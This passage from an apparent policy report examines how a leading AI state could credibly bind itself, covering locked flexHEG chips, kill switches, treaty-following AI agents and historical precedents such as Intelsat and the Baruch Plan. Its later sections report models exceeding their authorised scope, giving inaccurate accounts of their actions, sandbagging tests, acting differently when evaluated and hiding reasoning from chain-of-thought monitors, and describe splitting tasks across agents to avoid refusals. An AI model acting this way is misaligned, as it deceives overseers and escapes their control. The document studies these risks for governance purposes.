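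If someone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger the deletion of the secret keys inside and could also burn out microscopic fuses, making the AI chip permanently useless. The processor could encrypt model weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved flexHEG devices could decrypt them. This would close the main gap in the split-key scheme, because readable weights would exist only inside sealed devices.

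*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states could bind each other with chips that enforce agreed rules in hardware. The chips would accept a change to the rules only if all the parties, or a large share of them, had signed it with their own cryptographic keys. A government that owned the chips and the building housing them would still be unable to rewrite the rules alone, as long as the chips' enclosure resisted attack.

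Rival governments would also have to trust the device. They could design it together and publish every detail. Or each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and every chip would include both. If the two processors gave different results, the device would lock, so neither bloc could exploit a secret weakness in its own processor. Aarne and Petrie think the scheme would still be viable even if this raised the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent.

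They set out several ways to preserve a balance of power:

- The chips could enforce limits on the size of models, the data or the compute that goes into them. This is relatively feasible, but algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them faster.
- States could limit how many AI chips each of them has in its data centres. Tracking the chip supply would be enough for this.
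- The chips could enforce limits on what a model is able to do. This would be a more direct check on power, but developers can train models to do badly on tests, and nobody yet has a test that reliably prevents it.
- The leader could place copies of its best models on other states' flexHEG devices. The recipients could use them in private for as long as they liked, but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.
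- Each bloc could get a veto over the others' AI development, for instance by withholding the licences for much of their compute.

Aarne and Petrie also mention a joint project for all frontier AI, and capping armed forces at about their present size. The veto is perhaps the most interesting option because they do not expect states to use it often. A state that was falling behind could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but say it carries less risk of an explosion.

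Sharing models would give weaker states something useful before the shift. They would still depend on the leader for newer models, so their copies might be far behind within a year or two. The veto could prevent this gap from opening, provided the weaker states used it early enough.

A leading state would much rather offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It would keep its lead but promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy offensive weapons that threaten them. The parties can name some of this technology today, such as very advanced missile defence, but not weapons that nobody has thought of yet. By the time those appeared, the weaker states would have lost most of their bargaining power.

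Patell and Guest add that banning AI from weapons work might not be enough. An AI system that helps only with civilian science could still invent sensors or materials that people then use in weapons. A ban broad enough to prevent this would also block a lot of beneficial research.

#### How a state could escape the chips' rules

A state with its own chip industry could start making ordinary AI chips again. This would take time and give the other parties some warning. The parties could make it harder by keeping the chip supply chain spread across several countries.

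A secret flaw in the devices would be more dangerous, because a state that discovered one could unlock its chips overnight and then refuse to sign the update that repaired the rules, leaving every other state bound. This is why Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that enforces it. If one side broke a verification agreement, the other could return to the race at once.

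They support the general case for such agreements with a simple model of two rivals. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much to a state as the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning, a perceived catastrophe risk of about 10 per cent can be enough to keep it in the agreement. Without a catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times the present balance, so a risk of about 11 per cent cancels the gain.

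These numbers apply to rivals of similar strength. Suppose AI raises a state's chance of winning to 95 per cent and makes winning worth three times as much as the present balance. That state would then stay in the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 65 per cent. The other side's freedom to race is also worth little once it cannot catch up. After a large power shift, rules that the leading state cannot switch off would protect the others better than an agreement that everyone is free to leave, as long as the leading state had not found a flaw in those rules.

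#### How long would it take?

Patell and Guest cite the designers' estimate that flexHEGs might still need "several years" of development. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible, but expect that early ones may have weaker security and simpler rules. The parties would also have to deal with the millions of AI chips already in use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofitting existing hardware as well as building the protection into new chips. If an intelligence explosion began before most of the world's AI compute had this protection, the leading state could use ordinary chips throughout.

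### Weapons that can only defend

Another idea, though quite speculative, is to restrict the weapons that advanced AI might produce. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon might fire only after its sensors detect an attack. A state armed with nothing else could defend itself but not launch a first strike.

Rivals would have to check that the limits were real and that the owner could not remove them. The restricted weapons would also have to make up enough of the arsenal, since a state with enough unrestricted missiles could attack with those instead. Patell and Guest also worry about false information. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might disguise a real attack so that they stayed locked. In the negotiations, each side would have a reason to push for criteria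 that it secretly knew how to fool.

A geographical limit would be simpler, because the weapon would only need to detect its location. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not be used to retaliate against the rival either, so a nuclear power would want to keep some missiles without the limit.

Aarne and Petrie imagine drones with flexHEG chips and AI trained not to take part in offensive operations. They count this among the most speculative ideas in their report. It is unclear, for example, whether a strike on an enemy's launch sites in the middle of a war is offence or defence. They also don't know how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chips with ordinary ones when a war begins.

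Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. They show that a lock on a weapon can work, but they restrain individual officers, not the government that owns the weapon. Even these locks can make governments suspicious. According to Harack and colleagues, when the US considered sharing sensitive nuclear control technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that it might let Washington block Pakistan's own weapons. A government would have more reason to worry about a lock that its rivals had designed to stop it from attacking them.

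### Automatic penalties after a first strike

Patell and Guest also discuss automatic degradation, a system that would lock or destroy some of the leading state's most important assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if that state carried out a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres. The penalty could still work after a power shift because it wouldn't depend on a frightened government deciding to punish the strongest country in the world.

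The obvious danger of an automatic system is that a false alarm could trigger it, with no person there to question the alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the US had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning.

False alarms could easily outnumber real first strikes. Suppose that each year the leading state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a first strike, and the system has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting one that never happened. Even if the system detected every real strike, about 10 out of 11 alarms would be false. A rival could also fake evidence of a first strike, wait for the leading state's defences to shut down, and then attack.

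The parties could allow someone to stop the penalty, as the Security Council could have done by voting to continue sanctions relief for Iran. But a state strong enough to win a war might also be strong enough to get that vote. If no one can stop the penalty, it could cause a disaster that everyone saw coming. Patell and Guest suggest the penalty could lock assets for a limited time instead of destroying them. This would reduce the damage from a mistake, but a mild and temporary penalty is less likely to deter a state that expects to gain permanent dominance.

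### How the guarantees compare

| Guarantee | Readiness | What survives a large power shift | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or valuables in escrow | Possible today | Little, unless the deposit grows with the economy | The deposit is too small to matter |
| Chips sited abroad | Possible today, with serious security problems | The host's ability to destroy them, if it still dares | The leading state pressures the host or has enough chips at home |
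| Kill switches and licences | Simple versions need little new technology; locks inside chips need more work | A lot, if chips stop without permission and the lock holds | The leading state removes the lock, or a key-holder abuses it |
| Split key to the model weights | The cryptography is ready; secure use of the model is not | Protection of the stored weights, if enough holders resist pressure | Someone copies the weights in use, or the leading state trains a new model |
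| FlexHEG chips | Perhaps several years away | The agreed rules, until someone breaks the enclosure | A secret flaw frees one side, or the leading state makes ordinary chips |
| Defensive-only weapons | Speculative | A lot, if they make up nearly the whole arsenal | False sensor data or hidden ordinary weapons |
| Automatic degradation | Speculative | The penalty, because nobody has to decide to impose it | False triggers |

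Several of these guarantees would work better together. If the weights could run only on flexHEG chips, and most of those chips were abroad, the leading state would have to break the chips' enclosures and overcome the host countries before it could use the model freely.

A party to the agreement could still build replacements that are not bound by it. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem, because an AI system that obeys the agreement might help develop a successor that does not. The same applies to locked chips and restricted weapons, which lose their value as guarantees once their owner has enough unrestricted ones. Patell and Guest consider automatic penalties for trying to build replacements, but regard this idea as even more speculative.

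Controlling where new chips go is probably the most practical defence, since a new AI system needs chips to run on. The parties could start tracking chips from the factories before they have working flexHEGs or have agreed on what to keep abroad. This would at least limit how many unrestricted chips the leading state could fall back on.

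## Could AI systems be built to keep the treaty?

A locked chip limits which AI systems its owner can run, but a permitted system will still do whatever the owner asks. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building a limit into the AI itself. It focuses on AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and then act on their own. A treaty-following agent would obey its government except when doing so would breach a treaty named in advance.

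The treaty would be part of the text that developers train the agent to follow, so the agent wouldn't need to respect international law or fear punishment to comply. Companies already train models on such a document, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution.

Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, the agent would reason in writing, in what engineers call a chain of thought:

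1. It looks for treaty provisions that the goal or the plan might breach.
2. It works out the plausible readings of each provision.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty or the tribunal could set.
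5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

A full legal analysis of every action would be too expensive, so the agent might do one only in doubtful cases, or look up how other agents decided similar cases. The treaty would also have to specify which agents it covers. If it bound only the defence ministry's agents, the government could give the forbidden job to another department's agents.

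### Who decides what the treaty means?

The Vienna Convention already has rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter has to act in good faith and give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also has to consider later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents could use these rules. They also think negotiators could write much longer treaties for these agents, with separate provisions for a single military base or for a technology that does not exist yet.

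Some clauses will still be open to several readings. A government's lawyers usually pick a defensible reading that suits their client, and governments would probably want their agents to do the same. American and Chinese agents might apply the same clause differently. The proposed remedy is a special tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. It could also decide hypothetical cases before any agent faces them. Human judges would have the final say.

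However, a treaty's most powerful state can disable its tribunal. The US blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members left to hear appeals. An AI treaty would need a rule for what happens if its tribunal stops working, such as requiring AI agents to keep following the tribunal's last rulings.

An agent might also argue that the treaty binds only states, not agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi would close this loophole by naming the agents in the treaty and making each state legally responsible for what its agents do.

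Current models are fairly good at legal argument. In the 2025 Jessup moot court competition, AI-written submissions entered anonymously got average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. Governments could ignore this and test only whether an agent reaches acceptable conclusions, since they can't observe a human judge's reasoning directly either.

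### Why other states might believe the promise

Officials and soldiers who are told to break a treaty may refuse, leak the plan or worry about prosecution. An AI agent loyal only to its government has no such reasons to hold back. It might even break a treaty without orders if it expected its government to benefit. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

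Treaty-following agents would restore the possibility that orders to break a treaty are refused. Unlike sanctions, a refusal by the leading state's own agents doesn't depend on how strong the other parties are, so it could in principle still work after a large shift in power. Such agents might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that the same method could make promises to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable. That seems harder than keeping a ban on attacks, which an agent can do by refusing to help. If a government no longer wanted to share its wealth, it could stop ordering the payments. The agents managing its budget would then have to make the transfers without being asked, which would require giving them a lot of power.

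Patell and Guest discuss the simpler step of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into American model specs. The US has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could add the principle without waiting for a new treaty or a tribunal. Patell and Guest think that the clause would send a useful signal even if American officials could easily get around it, and that institutional rules could make it harder to remove.

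But "sovereignty" is vaguer than a well-drafted treaty clause, and other states would have no say in its interpretation. The US could also delete the sovereignty clause from the spec without other states' consent. If the spec were public, US rivals would at least notice the deletion, although a secret military model might have a different spec from the start.

### A military planner's request

Suppose the leading state and a rival have agreed not to use force against each other, including by cyberattack, except in self-defence. A military planner in the leading state asks an AI agent for a plan to disable the rival's air-defence radars for six hours. The planner says the rival is about to launch missiles.

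The agent has to decide whether switching off a radar counts as force and whether self-defence covers an attack that has not begun. International lawyers disagree on the second question, but the tribunal may have ruled on both. The agent also has to know whether the treaty is still in force, whether the request is part of an exercise, and above all whether the rival is really preparing to launch.

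An AI agent on a closed military network sees only what the military shows it, so it may have no independent way to find out whether an operation would break the treaty. The planner could give it false intelligence or describe a real operation as an exercise. The agent might also get the facts wrong without being deceived, because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that an agent could assume unlikely facts because they make its government's plan lawful.

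Outsiders could also mislead an AI system by spreading false records of how the parties have applied the treaty. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots, and in tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents rely only on authenticated records. This would protect their reading of the law, but they would also need trusted sensors, shared by the parties, to know what is happening at the rival's missile bases.

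If the agent refuses, the planner could divide the work among several agents. One could survey the rival's radar coverage, another could study the effects of a power failure, and a third could draw up a flight schedule, all of which are ordinary staff work. Even agents that recognise the overall plan as illegal may each conclude that only the others' tasks break the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi offer no full solution to this problem.

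A limit on legal risk can make this worse if agents apply it task by task. Suppose they accept any task with less than a 5 per cent chance of being a breach. If an operation consists of 40 tasks, each with an independent 3 per cent chance, the agents would accept all 40. Yet the chance that at least one is a breach is about 70 per cent. Someone or something would have to review the operation as a whole, and even then the planner could give the most revealing tasks to human staff.

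The agent would be more useful to a planner who wants to comply, because it could point out an unintended breach. It might delay a government determined to break the treaty and force it to tell more people about the plan, which would make a leak more likely.

### Do models stay within their limits?

*Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the design assumes an AI can reflect on a legal question and then decide to refuse. Some evidence suggests that written rules help. BrainAI Pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests in which models had to consult a set of principles against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in its o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

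A failure rate of 0.4 per cent is low for an office assistant. But if an agent failed to refuse forbidden requests at that rate, and each attempt were independent, a government that tried 500 times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting its help at least once.

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's tests included a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which went through a smaller set of tests.

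According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute stressed that it had tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. Both results can be true, since a model may behave well in everyday work and badly in a demanding cyber exercise, which is closer to what a military agent would face.

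Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, for example on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A treaty-following AI could similarly interpret the treaty correctly and still break it. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

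On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its newer model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised tasks without asking. It had also become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Armed forces would face the same trade-off, because they would want an agent that doesn't give up.

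None of these developers was trying to make a model obey a treaty, and training for that purpose might work better. OpenAI also plans to find the cause of the problems and to train later models with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for their proposal, which they intend for more capable ones. But the institute's results suggest that greater capability does not by itself make agents more obedient.

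### Could a rival check?

Other states would have to believe that the leading state's known models follow the treaty and that it has no secret ones. To rule out secret models, they would need to monitor chips. Anyone who holds a known model's weights can cheaply train away its refusals, so the leading state would have to show that its known models behave well in tests and that nobody has altered them since.

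The second part is easier. Inspectors could compare a hash of the running model's weights with that of the approved version. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that agents connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of a third party's agent.

A matching hash does not show how the model will behave in a war. Inspectors can test the model on a random sample of realistic cases, but they learn much less about unusual cases, or about a model that behaves differently when it notices a test. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If an agent can do this, checks on its chain of thought would be unreliable.

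Developers can be slow to notice what their own agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to Fortune's *openai to limit release of its asttra model astra* (2026). A foreign government with less access would probably take longer to notice.

After a power shift, the leading state could also replace the approved model with an unrestricted one. Chips that run only jointly approved models would prevent this for as long as their locks held. The two methods complement each other because a model can often distinguish an attack plan from a delivery schedule, which a chip cannot do.

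### Successors and inventions

Patell and Guest consider dealing with the succession problem through a rule that each compliant model helps with AI development only if the next model will carry the same guarantee, including this rule. They expect it to be extremely difficult to make this behaviour last over many generations. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. An intelligence explosion might produce ten generations very quickly.

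Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that policing its successors would require a model to have so much access and authority that governments would refuse to grant them, and that a misaligned model could abuse these powers. They suggest locking certified models against changes instead. A locked model stays compliant, but its owner can still train a new one elsewhere, so inspectors would have to watch training runs as well.

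Treaty-following AI would not stop civilian research from leading to better weapons. An agent that refuses to plan an attack on radars might have helped a university design a better sensor years earlier, and engineers could put that sensor into a missile that contains no advanced AI.

### What if the rules turn out to be wrong?

The harder a rule is to remove from an AI system, the more other states can rely on it, but the more damage it does if it is a bad rule. For example, a ban on cyberattacks might stop a state from shutting down a dangerous AI that had escaped onto servers in another member's territory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to bind themselves may leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. Patell and Guest add that a technology for permanently fixing good principles would work just as well for malicious ones.

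A permanent guarantee would also conflict with a basic safety measure. Many researchers want people to be able to change an AI system's goals after discovering a fault, and the guarantee would deliberately remove some of that ability. Given how often models exceeded their limits in 2026, this would be a serious loss.

An expiry date is the traditional safeguard against bad rules. In 1899, when nobody knew how aircraft would develop, states meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. But an aggressive government could wait for an AI treaty's expiry date to pass, as it could with assets in escrow. A tribunal that can reinterpret the rules removes the need for a fixed date, but its judges may gradually depart from what the parties agreed or give in to the strongest party.

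It may help to treat stopping an agent differently from changing it. The owner could be allowed to shut down an agent at any time, because an agent that is switched off cannot attack anyone. The owner would need the consent of most of the other parties to retrain it or edit its treaty rules. This would preserve the most urgent safety measure without letting the leading state release itself from its promise. Repairs would be slower, and the owner might have to show its rivals a weakness in its military AI before fixing it.

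## How were comparable international projects organised, and did their terms hold?

Locked chips and treaty-following agents have no track record, but governments have shared powerful technologies before. The most relevant success is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites and is Forethought's model for its proposed AGI project. The most relevant failure is the 1946 American offer to place atomic energy under international control. Each case depended on who paid, who voted and with what weight, where the equipment stood, who owned the technology and how a member could leave. These terms are relevant here only if they survived a change in power or interests.

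### Why the US took partners

In the early 1960s the US was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, and told it to build a global satellite system with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other country had joined. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) concludes that the US had the technology and the money to go ahead alone.

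The US government wanted partners mainly for political reasons. It hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to reach developing countries first, and imposing a satellite network on other countries would have undermined that effort. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, from building its planned network of satellites in lower orbits. That network would have needed expensive ground stations and would probably have served only rich countries.

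The US also depended on other countries for radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country, and for ground stations, since a satellite link needs one at each end. An American satellite would have been of little use for calls to France if France had refused to connect its telephones to it. Other countries kept this leverage after the satellites were in orbit.

The US government first thought Comsat might sign separate deals with individual countries. *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025) reports that European governments negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but Hadshar reports that they realised they lacked the technology. The US brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. It kept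 the talks out of the UN, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state.

### How the first voting rules worked

The interim terms took effect on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat. Britain published them as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each of the 19 founding members had a quota that set both its share of the costs and its votes. The US had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The first budget was $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million.

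States that joined later could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and each founder's quota shrank proportionally to make room. The American share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61, or about 50.6 per cent. Most decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the other members could not outvote the US.

On 14 important subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges and large contracts, a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The US had 61 votes, so it needed another 12.5 from other members. The European founders had 30.5 votes, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5, so Europe could defeat an American proposal by voting as a bloc.

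Urgent matters could eventually pass with fewer votes. If members disagreed for more than 60 days about the satellites for the global system, or about a budget item, contract or launch needed to get it started, the number of extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The US could then win with the support of only Canada, Japan and Australia. Europe could therefore only delay these decisions, though it could still block others indefinitely, such as those on the prices Intelsat charged. According to Hadshar, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously anyway.

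The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid, and Comsat managed them. Contracts went to the best bidder. Where bids were equally good, Comsat tried to spread the work among members' companies roughly by quota. Members could use inventions from this work in the system without paying royalties, except for rocket inventions. The US thus shared satellite technology but kept its monopoly on launches. A member could leave on three months' notice if it paid its debts and a share of the cost of existing contracts.

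### A promise to give up control

In return for accepting these terms, the Europeans got a commitment to renegotiate them. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could hope for a better deal later. The American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

The target date for the permanent terms was January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until their replacement was ready, so the US stood to gain from a deadlock. Talks began in February 1969, and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia in 1970 helped to produce a text in May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took effect in February 1973, three years late.

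| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (in force from 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Members, according to their quotas | Members, according to how much they used the satellites |
| Votes | Equal to the quota; at least 50.6 per cent for the US | By use on the board, up to 40 per cent for one member; one vote per state in the Assembly |
| Owner of the satellites | The members jointly | Intelsat |
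| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Rival systems | Contrary to the aim of a single global system | Permitted after consultation |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

Under the permanent terms, the US lost its veto as well as its majority. A board decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, the American governor could block the first route without help, but needed three other governors to join in blocking the second.

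The US kept its promise to give up control of Intelsat, although it could have stalled. By then it had most of what it wanted. Intelsat had chosen the high-orbit satellites that the US preferred and had reached global coverage in 1969. Hadshar describes this as the US trading long-term influence for speed and control of the early decisions. The US also risked little, because the permanent agreement did not apply to satellites used solely for national security.

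The US monopoly on launches gave it influence that did not depend on votes. Under *NSAM 338* (1965), a directive of President Johnson, the US backed a single global system and could withhold space technology. A later directive, *Space Assistance and Cooperation Policy*, allowed American help with launches only for projects consistent with agreements such as Intelsat, and the US government decided which projects qualified. When France and West Germany needed a rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in the 1970s, the US insisted that they not use the satellite commercially. This was one reason Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Pelton traces Ariane partly to Europe's wish to sell launches to Intelsat.

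### How Intelsat became a private company

As other countries used the satellites more, the American share of Intelsat fell. By 1996 Comsat held 19 per cent, still the largest share, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The formula had shifted influence away from the United States without new negotiations.

By then American interests had changed too. According to later GAO testimony, President Reagan decided in 1984 that more competition in Intelsat's market would serve the national interest. Under the permanent agreement, Intelsat's Assembly could only make recommendations about rival systems. Congress let a president go ahead with a rival system without the Assembly's approval, as long as the government explained its foreign-policy reasons and how it would limit the harm to Intelsat.

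PanAmSat, an American company, began launching its own satellites in 1988, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) reports that competitors complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits. Intelsat's leaders had come to think that an organisation of well over 100 states made decisions too slowly, and in 1999 Intelsat announced it would become a private company.

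In 2000 Congress set the conditions for Intelsat's privatisation in the ORBIT Act. Comsat had only about a fifth of the shares, but Intelsat needed American licences to serve the American market, and the act made those licences depend on how it privatised. The European Commission warned that this might conflict with world trade rules, but no formal dispute followed. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a Bermuda company, and the members received shares in proportion to their investments. According to *Communication Breakdown?*, the process was substantially completed in April 2005.

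Poorer members had the most to lose from Intelsat's privatisation. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. Hadshar argues that this was one reason rich members stopped supporting it. A small treaty organisation still monitors the private company's duty to serve countries with low incomes or few alternatives. The US had not broken the agreement, and many other members also wanted privatisation. But the poorer members' voting rights could not protect them from an American law that controlled access to a market Intelsat needed.

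### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Hadshar concludes from Intelsat that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that the US and its allies both gained more than they would have if the US had acted alone. The study recommends weighted voting with supermajorities, a small founding group and interim terms as ways to reach an agreement quickly. It defines AGI more narrowly, covering only cognitive work, and leaves open whether a joint AGI project would be desirable.

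Some of the differences Hadshar lists could help such a project. AGI might be worth so much that even a small share would satisfy an ally. The US also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Hadshar adds that this dependence could end once the US has its own chip industry or enough chips to develop AGI.

The military difference is much harder to overcome. A country that loses a vote on how to use AGI might lose its ability to defend itself. Intelsat's satellites did not threaten any member's survival. A member that lost a vote might pay more for telephone calls or miss out on a contract, and armed forces could build their own satellite systems.

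In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and it did, so by the time the US had to keep its promise, the other members were better able to insist on it. With AGI, the leading state may instead grow stronger between making a promise and having to keep it. Hadshar acknowledges that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects to become more dominant, and leaves for future work whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

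### The American offer of 1946

In 1946 the US was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under certain conditions. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on the plan. The committee's advisers, under David Lilienthal, wrote most of it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that inspections alone would fail. If countries could legally run their own plants for enriching uranium, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the enriched uranium. The report proposed an international authority that would control uranium mining and own every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could run safer activities themselves under licence. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then break the agreement, so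 inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

The report also addressed the risk that a country would seize the plants on its territory. In its view, an international guard could not stop a great power from doing this. It proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that if one seized its plants, the others could respond by using theirs. Forethought's proposal to keep half of an AGI project's data centres outside the US follows similar logic. But this kind of balance protects the others only if they can still catch up.

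President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the UN. Baruch kept the international authority and added penalties that no veto could block. Acheson thought this was a mistake, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules, and the demand gave Moscow another reason to refuse.

The US and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what should happen first. Under the Baruch Plan, the US would stop making bombs and dispose of the roughly nine it had only after the control system was working. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and then negotiate controls.

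Whether international control or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. If control came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its uranium mines, and the US could then declare the controls inadequate and keep its bombs. If disarmament came first, the US would destroy its bombs, and the Soviet Union could drag out the talks on inspections while it built its own. Exchanging concessions in small steps would have reduced the risk. Baruch proposed to proceed in stages, but he left their timing to later negotiations. Even after destroying all its bombs, the US would still have known how to build them.

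The veto mattered to Moscow because countries friendly to the US had a large majority in the UN. Without a veto, that majority could have run part of the Soviet energy industry and ordered punishments against the Soviet Union. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The talks had failed by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

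The Soviet Union might have rejected the plan even on different terms. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already given him American designs. He had little reason to accept a deal that left the US with more experience when he could have his own bomb in a few years. Many American scientists expected the US monopoly to last about five years, which made an early deal attractive to the US but gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait. A country that is behind in AI but expects to catch up might wait for the same reason.

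### Money, parts and possession

No later project has tried to take control of the most powerful weapon of its day, but several show how well particular kinds of terms work.

| Project | Who pays | Who decides | Equipment and technology | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, a particle physics laboratory founded in 1954 | Members, by national income | One vote per member | On the French-Swiss border; CERN publishes its results | Notice, effective at the end of the next financial year |
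| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, under a treaty in force since 2007 | The EU about 45 per cent, six other members about 9 per cent each, mostly in components | A council that seeks consensus | In southern France; members share the know-how | After ten years, except the host; it still owes its share of construction |
| International Space Station, under an agreement of 1998 | Each partner for its own part | Partners by consensus, with NASA in the lead | In orbit; each partner owns what it supplied | One year's notice |
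| Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company founded in 1973 | Shareholders | Shareholders, with France in control | In southern France; the process was French | By giving up its shares |

#### CERN and ITER

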